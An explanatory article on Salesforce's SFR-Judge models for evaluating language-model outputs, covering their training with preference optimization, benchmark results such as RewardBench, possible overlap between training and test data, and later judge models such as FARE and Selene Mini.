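# SFR-Judge: Salesforce's 2024 models for evaluating the outputs of language models

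## What SFR-Judge is and what a judge model does

SFR-Judge is a family of three language models that evaluate text written by other language models. Salesforce AI Research announced it in September 2024. The models have 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Given a user's request, each model can pick the better of two responses, score a single response from 1 to 5, or decide whether a response meets a stated requirement. It also writes an explanation of its verdict. A model used this way is called a judge model, and the practice is often called LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model.

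Developers want to know whether a new model writes better answers than the old one, but most open-ended requests have no answer key. The established method is to recruit and train people, have them rate the responses and then audit the ratings. Salesforce AI Research's *Accelerating Your Model Evaluation and Fine-tuning with SFR-Judge* (2024), the post that announced the models, argued that this process cannot keep up with the pace at which new models appear. A cheaper method is to have a strong general-purpose model such as GPT-4 rate the responses. But such models' ratings often correlate poorly with people's, according to *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a technical report on a rival judge with 8 billion parameters. The order and length of the responses can also sway the ratings. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes SFR-Judge, added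 that the most capable models are often closed and that their owners keep changing the model behind the interface. A developer who measures progress with such a model cannot be sure that it is still judging by the same standard. These problems explain the interest in models trained specifically to evaluate.

Evaluation has another use, inside training itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores the responses of the model in training, and the training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, described the usual construction. Developers take a copy of a language model and replace its last layers, which would otherwise predict the next word, with a layer that outputs one number, r. They then train the copy on pairs of responses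 between which people have chosen, so that the numbers fit this formula:

P(people prefer response 1 to response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If the two responses score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one is about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction.

A number of this kind comes without reasons. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, a paper on another judge model, Con-J, criticizes such reward models for this and adds that they readily absorb biases from their training data. A generative judge instead writes its verdict as text, including any score. It is also easier to redirect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* that the same judge can give a yes or no, a numerical score or detailed feedback if the prompt is changed.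 However, writing an explanation takes longer than computing one number. Wang and colleagues considered the delay negligible when a judge prepares training data for another model, but conceded that it matters when a judge has to choose among candidate answers while a user waits. A generative judge can also serve as a reward model when its judgments are used to train another model.

### The three models

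Peifeng Wang, Austin Xu, Yilun Zhou, Caiming Xiong and Shafiq Joty wrote the paper at Salesforce AI Research. They first posted it on 23 September 2024, three days before the company's announcement, and last revised it on 12 September 2025. They published it at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing, in Suzhou in November 2025.

Salesforce made the three SFR-Judge models by training existing instruction-following models further with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. Two of the starting models belong to Meta's Llama 3.1 series and the third is Mistral NeMo. The SFR-Judge models have longer names on the public leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark for judges and reward models. SkyworkAI's *Introduction to Skywork Critic Series Models* reproduces those names in a table from September 2024.

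| Model | Starting model | Name on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge-8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SFR-LLaMa-3.1-8B-Judge-r |
| SFR-Judge-12B | Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct | SFR-nemo-12B-Judge-r |
| SFR-Judge-70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | SFR-LLaMa-3.1-70B-Judge-r |

Work from outside Salesforce tends to use some form of the leaderboard name. *Atla Selene Mini*, for instance, lists the smallest model as SFR-LLaMA-3.1-8B-Judge.

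### What goes in and what comes out

Wang and colleagues write a judge's input as x = (p, i, r), where p is the protocol, which specifies the task and the rules and criteria for evaluation, i is the user's instruction, and r is the response or pair of responses to evaluate. The output is y = {c, j}, where c is the critique, or written reasoning, and j is the judgement, or verdict.

In a pairwise comparison, r contains two responses, labelled A and B, and the judgement is one of those letters. For RewardBench, the team told the judge to check first how precisely each response follows the instruction, and only then to consider qualities such as accuracy and level of detail. If the instruction contained harmful content, the judge was to put safety first. It was not to answer "both" or "neither", or to let the order or length of the responses influence its choice. For another benchmark, Auto-J,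 the team also allowed a tie.

For a single rating, the judge gets one response and a rubric that explains the marks, and it returns a whole number from 1 to 5. The team's test prompts also included a reference answer. This task is harder than it looks because there is no second response to compare with, and people also need more time for it than for a pairwise choice. But it may be more useful. Atla's developers held over 100 user interviews, and *Atla Selene Mini* reports that in practice users prefer scores, which can express degree, such as how badly a response invents facts, and that pairwise comparisons seldom come up in industry.

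In classification, the judge also receives one response, together with a criterion, and answers Yes or No. The criterion can be very narrow. One example in the team's prompt for the benchmark InfoBench is whether every sentence of a text uses the second person, and the answer is No if even one sentence does not. In LLM-AggreFact, the other classification benchmark, the judge reads a document and a claim and answers whether the document supports everything in the claim.

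In all three tasks, the model writes its critique before its judgement, so the judgement can draw on the reasoning in the critique. When Wang and colleagues asked SFR-Judge-8B for the judgement alone, its average pairwise accuracy over seven benchmarks fell only from 80.97% to 80.05%. The loss was larger in single rating, where the correlation between its marks and the reference marks fell from 0.68 to 0.58 (a correlation of 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together). The critique therefore improves the model's marks in single rating, but in pairwise comparison it is mainly useful to the reader.

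### An example with two e-mails

Wang and colleagues print one pairwise comparison in full. In it, a user asks for a friendly e-mail saying they cannot join today's meeting. The e-mail should give a made-up reason that is easy to understand and serious enough, but won't lead to awkward questions from coworkers the next day.

Response A is the more polished email. It has a subject line, a greeting to the team, an apology and a promise to catch up on the notes. Its excuse is that NASA has chosen the sender for a surprise mission to help identify a mysterious object in the solar system. Response B is short and rather clumsy. It opens with a stray remark about honesty, gives a transportation issue as the excuse, offers remote contact for anything critical and suggests that someone else cover the day's tasks. The benchmark labels B as the better response. A's excuse would provoke the questions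 the user hopes to avoid.

All three SFR-Judge models picked B. Their output has this form:

```
**Reasoning:** The critique, in ordinary prose.

**Result:** B
```

SFR-Judge-70B's critique called the NASA story unbelievable and likely to lead to awkward questions. It described a transportation issue as serious enough to justify the absence without inviting further inquiry. According to SFR-Judge-12B's critique, coworkers might take the story for a joke. SFR-Judge-8B's critique was milder and said the elaborate reason might make people curious.

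The fixed format lets a program extract the verdict, so a model that strays from it is of little use as a judge. The team also tried a prompt that asks for the pros and cons of each response before the verdict. With that prompt, the original NeMo model, before any judge training, struggled to follow the format and averaged 27.5% on the pairwise benchmarks, compared with 81.6% for SFR-Judge-12B.

On the two e-mails, all three models again chose B with the pros-and-cons prompt, but their critiques were less sound than their verdicts. All three listed as an advantage of A that its reason would not, or probably would not, lead to awkward questions, then listed as a drawback that coworkers might be curious or sceptical. Only SFR-Judge-70B remarked on the odd opening line of B, and only with this prompt. A correct judgement can evidently follow a critique that contradicts itself, which matters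 when explanations are offered as a reason to trust a judge.

Three older judges, Auto-J and both sizes of Prometheus 2, chose the NASA e-mail. Auto-J's critique praised the e-mail's creativity, while the smaller Prometheus 2 chose it after noting in its critique that the story could raise questions. The team picked this example to show its own models in a good light, so it illustrates the task but is weak evidence of how often each judge is right.

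### How RewardBench works

The e-mails come from RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington. Each item has an instruction, a better response and a worse one. The team looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in a program or a false statement. The items fall into four categories.

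| Category | Items | Typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A thorough, correct answer and a plainly weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer that follows the instruction and one that only looks good |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal of a dangerous request and a harmful answer |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | A correct program or mathematical solution and a faulty one |

Chat Hard, the source of the e-mails, draws mostly on LLMBar, a collection that includes pairs made to fool judge models. Safety also tests whether a judge wrongly prefers a refusal. In 250 of its items, the instruction contains alarming words but is harmless, so the better response is the one that answers.

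A reward model that outputs only numbers scores the two responses separately, and Lambert and colleagues count its choice as correct if the better response gets the higher score. A generative judge such as SFR-Judge reads both responses together and picks the better one. Both kinds of model are measured by the percentage of correct choices, and random guessing gives 50%.

Every item counts equally within each category except Reasoning, where the 447 mathematics items together make up half of the score and the 984 programming items make up the other half. The overall score is an average of the category scores. Lambert and colleagues originally included a fifth category of older test sets at half weight, but the scores reported for SFR-Judge leave it out. SFR-Judge-70B, one of two models in the family to pass 90%, scored 96.9 in Chat, 84.8 in Chat Hard, 91.6 in Safety and 97.6 in Reasoning,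 and its overall score of 92.7 is the plain mean of these. Because the categories differ so much in size, some items affect the overall score far more than others. For example, one Chat item affects it about five and a half times as much as one programming item.

### What Salesforce released

The announcement listed the code as "coming soon", and the 2025 conference paper links to a repository named sfrjudge. Running the models also requires their weights, the values of all their parameters.

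In the instructions for *JETTS*, a 2025 benchmark, Zhou, Xu and colleagues, the same five researchers who developed SFR-Judge, wrote that "due to company policy" they could neither release the models' weights nor provide access to them over the internet. They hoped to do so in the future. SkyworkAI's leaderboard table offers weaker evidence that the models are closed. It marks open-source models with an asterisk, and none of the three SFR-Judge models has one, but neither does Meta's Self-taught Evaluator, a version of which outsiders can download.

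There is no sign that this has changed. In May 2026, the list of Salesforce's public collections shown beside its *SFR-Embedding Models* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face did not include SFR-Judge. It did include FARE, a later family of judges that Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*. Salesforce offers FARE for download for research only. Without the weights, researchers elsewhere cannot repeat the tests of SFR-Judge or try it on new ones. *Atla Selene Mini* therefore compares its own model with published figures for SFR-Judge-8B.

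## How the models were trained

Wang and colleagues started from 22 existing datasets of model outputs that had already been judged. People judged the outputs in 17 of them, and other models judged those in the other five. The human judges included visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, who voted between two chatbots' answers. Fourteen datasets supplied pairwise comparisons, seven single ratings and five yes-or-no labels, with four datasets counted twice because they served two tasks. The benchmark RewardBench draws on some of the same sources. The team wrote an evaluation rubric for each dataset and kept the annotators' original instructions where it could find them.

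The team mainly chose datasets with responses from 2023 or later. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that the age of the responses matters. They trained judges on older models' solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems and tested them on newer models' solutions. The older models solved about a fifth of the problems, and the newer ones nearly half. Every judge did worse on the newer solutions. Retraining on newer solutions consistently raised accuracy, so the mismatch caused at least part of the drop, although stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. The test did not include SFR-Judge, but Wang and colleagues concede that their models may need new annotations as language models develop.

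### From a label to a preference pair

Datasets labelled by people typically contain a verdict but no critique, because written critiques are expensive to collect. Wang and colleagues therefore had a teacher model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, write the critiques. For each input, it produced 20 complete evaluations, with enough randomness (a temperature of 0.7) for them to differ. The team used evaluations whose final verdict matched the dataset's label as preferred outputs and the rest as rejected ones.

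Suppose that, for one input, response B is labeled as better, and that 14 of the teacher's 20 evaluations end in a verdict for B and six in a verdict for A. Any of the 14 can be the preferred evaluation in a preference pair, and any of the six can be the rejected one. If all 20 had favored B, the input would have produced no pair, because there would have been no evaluation to reject. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, avoided this problem when they trained the judge Con-J. They gave the model a correct hint and an incorrect hint about which answer was better, and had it write an evaluation to match each.

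Sorting by verdict does not check the reasoning, so an evaluation that reaches the correct verdict by a bad argument still counts as preferred. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the teacher's critiques agreed with its verdicts. They considered this omission harmless because their finished models' critiques scored well for factual accuracy. But sorting by verdict does not catch faults like the self-contradicting critiques of the two e-mails.

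### Three kinds of pair

The full training set has 680,000 preference pairs of three kinds. The team balanced the labels so that a judge could not do well in training just by favouring one verdict.

| Kind of pair | Share | Preferred output | Rejected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique with judgement | 70% (476,000) | An evaluation with the correct verdict | An evaluation with a wrong verdict |
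| Judgement alone | 15% (102,000) | The correct verdict | A wrong verdict |
| Response deduction | 15% (102,000) | The original response or responses | A reconstruction by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |

The first kind of pair teaches the judge to reason its way to a verdict. But a critique may run to a hundred words while the verdict is a single letter, so most of the training signal can go to words that only make the text coherent. To make the second kind, the team deleted the critiques from pairs of the first kind and changed the prompt to ask for the verdict alone, so that all of the training signal concerns the verdict.

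In response deduction, the judge receives the evaluation instructions, the user's request and a correct evaluation, and must write the response that the evaluation describes (or both responses, in a pairwise comparison). The preferred output is the original response, even if it was poor, because the aim is to teach the judge what kind of response leads to a given verdict. Wang and colleagues used a small model to generate the rejected reconstructions. They reasoned that a critique never preserves everything in a response, so even a more capable model's reconstruction would be worse than the original. For the evaluations themselves, they used the 70B teacher to generate both the preferred and rejected outputs, after testing harder and easier rejected outputs.

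### The loss

Training adjusts the parameters of a model M, which starts as an ordinary instruction-following model, to reduce a quantity called the loss. A second copy of the starting model, M₀, stays fixed for comparison. For an input x with preferred output y⁺ and rejected output y⁻, the loss is

L = −log M(y⁺|x) / (|y⁺| + |x|) − log σ( β log[M(y⁺|x) / M₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[M(y⁻|x) / M₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here M(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y when given x, and M₀(y|x) is the same probability for the fixed copy. The lengths |y⁺| and |x| are counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, log is the natural logarithm, and β is a positive constant the developers choose.

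The first term is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the preferred output. The second is the DPO loss, whose two log-ratios measure how far training has moved the model from its fixed copy on each output. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the DPO loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.693.

Suppose some training has brought the log-ratios to +2 and −3. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as its fixed copy to write the preferred output, and about one-twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. With β set to 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the DPO loss has fallen to 0.474. A larger β would have given a lower loss for the same change, so moving the model further from its starting point could have reduced the loss by less.

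The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, which is 5 in this case. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, even though the correct evaluation would have become less likely than it was at the start. The SFT term counteracts this. Wang and colleagues thought it suitable because their preferred outputs, whose verdicts match the labels, are close to ideal answers. In other uses of DPO, the preferred output may only be the less bad of the two.

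The paper's printed equation omits the logarithm in front of each ratio. The standard form includes it, both in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) and in the loss that Ye and colleagues used for Con-J. The omission is almost certainly a misprint, because a plain ratio cannot fall below zero. With β at 0.1, making a rejected output less likely could change the expression inside σ by at most 0.1, so the model would learn very little from its rejected examples, and learning from those is the reason for using DPO.

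Ye and colleagues suggest that a judge needs rejected examples because a model that only imitates correct evaluations can learn their shared wording without learning to tell which answer has errors. For example, "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" is a correct evaluation of one input, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is correct for another.

### What each part contributed

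Wang and colleagues trained several versions of the 8B judge, leaving out a different part of the training method each time. The table gives average accuracy on the pairwise and classification benchmarks, and average correlation with reference scores in single rating.

| Version of the 8B model | Pairwise | Classification | Single rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no judge training | 71.3% | 82.4% | 0.55 |
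| SFT only | 73.2% | 82.8% | 0.66 |
| Without judgement-only pairs | 76.3% | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| Without response deduction | 80.3% | 84.8% | 0.70 |
| Full recipe (SFR-Judge-8B) | 80.9% | 85.4% | 0.68 |

In pairwise comparison, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone gained 1.9 points over the base model, while the full training method gained 9.6. The judgement-only pairs account for 4.6 of those 9.6 points, although they make up just 15% of the data and the judge still wrote critiques in the test. But in single rating, SFT alone produced most of the improvement.

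The evidence for response deduction, the most original part of the method, is much weaker. Including it added 0.6 points in both pairwise comparison and classification, but single rating was slightly better without it. With only one figure for each version, differences this small could be due to chance variation between training runs.

The gains also depended on the size of the model. With the same prompts before and after training, pairwise accuracy rose by 9.6 points for the 8B model and 9.7 for the 12B model, but only 3.5 for the 70B model, from 80.8% to 84.3%. The 70B model's base was also the teacher, so it could already write the evaluations it was trained on and could learn only from the labels showing which ones were right. The smaller models also learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and after training SFR-Judge-8B matched the untrained 70B model.

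### Further training for a narrower task

Wang and colleagues also tested whether SFR-Judge-8B is a good starting point for a more specialized judge. They used ContextualJudgeBench as the test, which has 2,000 pairs of responses that rely on supplied documents, as summaries do. For training, they made 12,500 comparisons from RAGTruth, a dataset that marks which responses are faithful to their sources, and applied DPO again, without response deduction.

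After further training, SFR-Judge-8B scored 55.6%, slightly above the 55.3% of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45.2% after the same training. The benchmark normally requires a judge to choose correctly with the responses in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. Both models got these scores with β set to 0.01, the lowest of five values tried, which let them move furthest from their starting points. SFR-Judge-8B lost little of its general accuracy during this training.

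The ten-point gap is good evidence that broad judge training carries over to a specialized task. But SFR-Judge-8B, unlike plain Llama, had already been trained on this material in the form of yes-or-no questions, because RAGTruth was among the 22 original datasets. The benefit may therefore be smaller in an unfamiliar domain.

### Selene Mini and other uses of DPO

In January 2025 the company Atla released a judge trained in much the same way. The model, described in *Atla Selene Mini*, also starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and its training also combines DPO with an SFT term. Atla used 577,000 data points from 16 public datasets. Like Wang and colleagues, it mixed pairs with critiques (70%) and without them (30%), but it did not use response deduction. Training took 16 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

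The main change was in the critiques. Atla prompted a model to argue for the right verdict and for a chosen wrong one, rather than relying on a teacher model's mistakes. This gave a pair for every input, but the critique did not fit the verdict in 23.7% of the rejected evaluations and 0.8% of the preferred ones. Atla removed the faulty preferred evaluations, a check that the SFR-Judge recipe lacked.

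Selene Mini scored 0.891 on RewardBench and SFR-Judge-8B scored 0.887, a negligible difference on a 2,985-item test. SFR-Judge-8B was ahead on seven of the 11 benchmarks in Atla's comparison, some by tiny margins. Selene Mini had the higher overall average, 0.756 to 0.749, largely because it led by 0.613 to 0.520 on FLASK, a single-rating benchmark. The two training recipes produced judges of about equal quality, though Selene Mini was better at assigning scores.

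Other developers used the same methods in different ways. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) uses SFT first to teach the format of a step-by-step evaluation, then DPO to make the verdicts more accurate. *FairJudge* (2026) takes the preferred outputs from a stronger teacher and the rejected ones from the judge in training or a weaker model.

### Why Salesforce moved away from DPO

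The Salesforce group found that the approach worked poorly for difficult reasoning. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) further trained an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B, on about 10,000 comparisons of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and logical reading problems. Llama-3.1-70B was again the teacher. They tested the results on JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs each contain a right and a wrong answer by GPT-4o. To score on a pair, a judge must also pick the right answer in both orders here.

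DPO lowered accuracy from 49.1% to 46.6%, and SFT lowered it to 42.9%. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it to 52.0%, and a variant that compares evaluations across both orders of the responses raised it to 56.9%. In GRPO, the judge writes a group of evaluations for one input, and training makes those with correct verdicts more likely and the others less likely. This doesn't require a teacher. Other developers also trained judges with GRPO, and *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) lists two of them, J1 and PaTaRM, beside SFR-Judge.

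*J4R* suggests that the older methods probably failed because a teacher's evaluations differ from those the student would write itself, and because the teacher's ability limits what the student can learn. That limit cannot be strict, since SFR-Judge-70B surpassed its teacher by 3.5 points. The experiment was also far smaller than SFR-Judge's training and started with a model that was already a judge.

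For FARE, the family of judges they introduced in October 2025, Xu and colleagues gave up both the teacher and DPO. They repeated the objection that a teacher's outputs differ from the student's, and they judged reinforcement learning too slow and costly for the 2.5 million samples they had collected. Their alternative, rejection-sampling SFT, works in rounds:

1. The current judge writes four evaluations for each input in a large batch.
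2. The developers keep one evaluation with a correct verdict, chosen at random, and drop any input for which all four are wrong.
3. The judge learns to imitate the evaluations they kept, and the improved judge starts on the next batch.

FARE's training thus discards wrong evaluations instead of using them as rejected examples. It also differs from the SFT in the earlier ablation, which did little for pairwise accuracy on its own. There the judge imitated a teacher's evaluations, while FARE imitates its own successful ones and generates new ones after every round. FARE's training kept the judgement-only examples and raised their share to 40% for FARE-8B and 60% for FARE-20B. Response deduction is not among its five training tasks.

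On JudgeBench, FARE-8B scored 55.7% and FARE-20B scored 64.3%, compared with 21.1% for Selene Mini and 60.0% for the 70B version of J1. In another test, judges picked the best of ten solutions that Llama-3.1-8B had written for each problem in the MATH dataset. When FARE-20B chose, 50.8% of the final answers were correct, about 14 points more than with SFR-Judge-70B and close to the 53.5% a perfect judge would have achieved.

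Not all of this progress is due to the training method. FARE was trained on nearly four times as much data, with an emphasis on reasoning, and started from newer base models. FARE-20B's base model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, scored 59.4% on JudgeBench before any judge training. SFR-Judge-70B was still slightly better than FARE-20B at single rating of chat responses, which was the smallest part of FARE's training data. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.655 with human marks, compared with 0.633 for FARE-20B.

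## RewardBench scores and performance as a reward model

The table compares the three SFR-Judge models with three other judges on RewardBench, using public scores that Wang and colleagues collected. Skywork-Critic-70B and Self-taught Evaluator are especially useful comparisons because they also start from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

| Judge | Overall | Reasoning | Chat Hard | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
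| Skywork-Critic-70B | 93.3 | 95.5 | 87.9 | 96.6 | 93.1 |
| SFR-Judge-70B | 92.7 | 97.6 | 84.8 | 96.9 | 91.6 |
| SFR-Judge-12B | 90.3 | 95.1 | 82.2 | 97.2 | 86.5 |
| Self-taught Evaluator (70B) | 90.0 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 96.9 | 89.6 |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 88.7 | 95.1 | 77.7 | 95.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 86.7 | 86.6 | 76.1 | 96.1 | 88.1 |

These judges have similar scores in Chat. SFR-Judge-70B got its highest score in Reasoning and its lowest in Chat Hard. Its average would be 91.1 without Reasoning and 95.4 without Chat Hard. Most of its lead over Self-taught Evaluator also comes from Reasoning, where Self-taught Evaluator scored 9.2 points lower, though it scored slightly higher in Chat Hard. SFR-Judge-8B leads GPT-4o overall only because of its Reasoning score. Over the other three categories, GPT-4o averages 86.8 and SFR-Judge-8B averages 86.5.

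Salesforce AI Research announced that its models held first, second and fourth place among generative judges on 20 September 2024. The scores in the table match this ranking if the Skywork-Critic models are excluded. SkyworkAI claimed first place for Skywork-Critic-70B in the same month, and its copy of the leaderboard ranks the SFR-Judge models second, third and fifth. Both companies may have been right when they checked the leaderboard. Salesforce also claimed that its two larger models were the first generative judges to pass 90%, which does not depend on when the leaderboard was checked.

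Some reward models that output only a number already scored higher than SFR-Judge. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, with about a ninth of SFR-Judge-70B's parameters, scored 92.9. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B later reached 95.0, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) still uses SFR-Judge's scores as a point of comparison, listing them beside those of a new 8B reward model that averages 93.6.

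### Where the Reasoning pairs come from

The Reasoning score matters so much that it should be checked against the training data. Lambert and colleagues took all the mathematics pairs from PRM800K, a dataset of model-written solutions, and all the programming pairs from HumanEvalPack, which has 164 tasks in each of six programming languages. SFR-Judge's training data included PRM800K and CommitPack, a collection of code changes. The 2023 paper that introduced HumanEvalPack also introduced CommitPack.

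SFR-Judge may not have seen any test items, even though its training data and the test share a source. PRM800K could have supplied different problems for training, and CommitPack and HumanEvalPack are separate datasets. But even if no items were repeated, training on PRM800K could familiarize a judge with the kind of faulty solution that appears in the test. Wang and colleagues do not describe a check for overlap.

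SkyworkAI's judge, which overtook SFR-Judge-70B, needs a similar caveat, even though SkyworkAI said it had verified that its training data contained no RewardBench test information. It referred readers to version 0.1 of its preference dataset for details, but *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* notes that version 0.2 dropped 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

Overlap is unlikely to explain all of SFR-Judge's improvement. On SkyworkAI's copy of the leaderboard, the original Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scores 86.0 in Reasoning and 70.2 in Chat Hard. SFR-Judge-70B scores 11.6 points higher in Reasoning and 14.6 points higher in Chat Hard. Of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, 419 come from LLMBar, which is not among SFR-Judge's training sources. Differences in the prompts may account for part of both gains.

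### The other twelve benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested the judges on six more pairwise benchmarks, four single-rating benchmarks and two classification benchmarks. The averages below are for the largest model and GPT-4o, and the pairwise averages include RewardBench.

| Task | SFR-Judge-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison (accuracy) | 84.25% | 76.78% |
| Single rating (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.75 |
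| Classification (accuracy) | 85.60% | 85.47% |

SFR-Judge-70B has a clear lead only in pairwise comparison, where it still leads by 82.8% to 75.5% on average when RewardBench is excluded. The team ran each of the other six pairwise benchmarks twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and reported the better result. This somewhat raises every judge's score, but it could help a judge more if its verdicts depend heavily on the order, so it probably does not explain SFR-Judge's lead.

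Some of SFR-Judge-70B's lead over GPT-4o may come from familiarity with the test material. PreferenceBench, on which SFR-Judge-70B scored 96.25% and GPT-4o 78.58%, was made to match the training data of the Prometheus 2 judges, and SFR-Judge's training included Prometheus data. With PreferenceBench also excluded, the lead on the five remaining benchmarks is 5.3 points. FeedbackBench, a single-rating benchmark, has the same connection to Prometheus. SFR-Judge-70B's ratings there had a correlation of 0.93 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o. Without FeedbackBench, GPT-4o is slightly ahead in single rating, by 0.74 to 0.73.

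In its announcement, Salesforce said SFR-Judge performed best on ten of the 13 benchmarks. The tables in the 2025 conference paper no longer support that count, because an SFR-Judge model leads on only three of the seven pairwise benchmarks (Auto-J, HHH and PreferenceBench). Skywork-Critic-70B leads on three others and GPT-4o on one. The 70B SFR-Judge model's results are still good, since it performs about as well as GPT-4o at rating and classification and better at comparison.

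### Training another model with SFR-Judge

Choosing the better of two fixed responses is only a proxy for the work of a reward model. Wang and colleagues tested that work directly by using SFR-Judge-70B to train a smaller model:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote several responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public dataset.
2. SFR-Judge-70B gave each response a score from 1 to 5, adding a point for each criterion the response met.
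3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a preference pair.
4. The team trained a model on these pairs with DPO.
5. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and reports how often the model wins.

The model trained this way won 42.48% of the comparisons. Models trained with two other reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM, won 39.25% and 40.5%.

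The result shows that SFR-Judge-70B can serve as a reward model, but it is weak evidence that generative judges make better reward models. PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters and ArmoRM has 8 billion, so SFR-Judge-70B was much larger than both. The team also took the figures for PairRM and ArmoRM from an earlier paper instead of repeating those runs. If each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts is treated as a simple win or loss, the standard error of a win rate near 42% is about 1.7 points, nearly as large as the lead over ArmoRM.

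GPT-4 Turbo grades the responses on AlpacaEval. SFR-Judge was trained partly on judgements in the Prometheus data, which GPT-4 generated, so the judge and the grader may give high scores to some of the same qualities. If so, a higher win rate would partly reflect this agreement, and human readers might see less improvement.

In a second version of the experiment, SFR-Judge-70B rewrote the low-scoring responses using its own critiques. The rewritten response became the preferred output in each pair, and the original became the rejected one. This raised the win rate to 44.29%. Wang and colleagues credit the judge's critiques and its training in response deduction. But when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did the rewriting without judge training, the win rate was 43.59%, only 0.7 points lower. Most of the benefit of rewriting may come from having a 70B model write the preferred responses for an 8B model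 to learn from.

### Choosing among answers in JETTS

In 2025, the same Salesforce researchers (Zhou et al.) gave their judges a harder test, the JETTS benchmark. They measured whether ten judges could improve eight other models' answers at inference time, without further training, on tasks in mathematics, programming and instruction following.

In reranking, a model writes ten answers to a question and the judge picks one. One of the ten is the greedy answer, which the model produces by always taking the most likely next word. The judge compares all 45 possible pairs of answers in both orders, which makes 90 comparisons. An answer gets a point for winning in both orders, and the two answers share the point if the verdict changes. Zhou and colleagues measure the benefit as normalized helpfulness:

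h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy)

Here p_judge is the accuracy of the answers the judge picks, p_greedy is the accuracy of the greedy answers, and p_oracle is the accuracy of a perfect judge, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one among the ten. A value of 1 means the judge is perfect, 0 means its picks are no more accurate than the greedy answers, and a negative value means they are less accurate.

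On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the greedy answers of Llama 3.1 8B were correct 85.67% of the time. A perfect judge would have raised this to 96.44%, and SFR-Judge-70B raised it to 93.71%. Its helpfulness was (93.71 − 85.67) / (96.44 − 85.67), or about 0.75. SFR-Judge-8B reached 89.08%, a helpfulness of about 0.32. Taking the most common of the ten final answers, which needs no judge, gave 90.83%.

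This was an unusually good case for SFR-Judge-70B. The averages over all models and datasets are much lower:

| Evaluator | Reranking | Beam search | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge-70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| SFR-Judge-12B | 0.013 | 0.047 | 0.943 |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| Best ordinary reward model | 0.113 | – | – |
| Best process reward model | – | 0.195 | – |
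| No help from a judge | 0 | 0 | 1 |

SFR-Judge-70B improved reranking more than the best ordinary reward model did, but it needed 90 comparisons, while the reward model needed only ten scores and had at most 27 billion parameters. SFR-Judge could avoid the comparisons by scoring each answer separately, but the judges did worse that way: they were too lenient and often gave several answers the same top score. This is a weakness of the kind of scoring used to produce the training pairs for AlpacaEval.

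In JETTS, reranking with the two smaller SFR-Judge models barely improved on the greedy answer. SFR-Judge-8B scores only four points below SFR-Judge-70B on RewardBench, but its average helpfulness in reranking is about a fifth as large. To explain this gap, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge may find the right response in a RewardBench pair by its style or formatting, because the two responses come from different writers. Such clues are scarcer in JETTS, where one model writes all ten answers.

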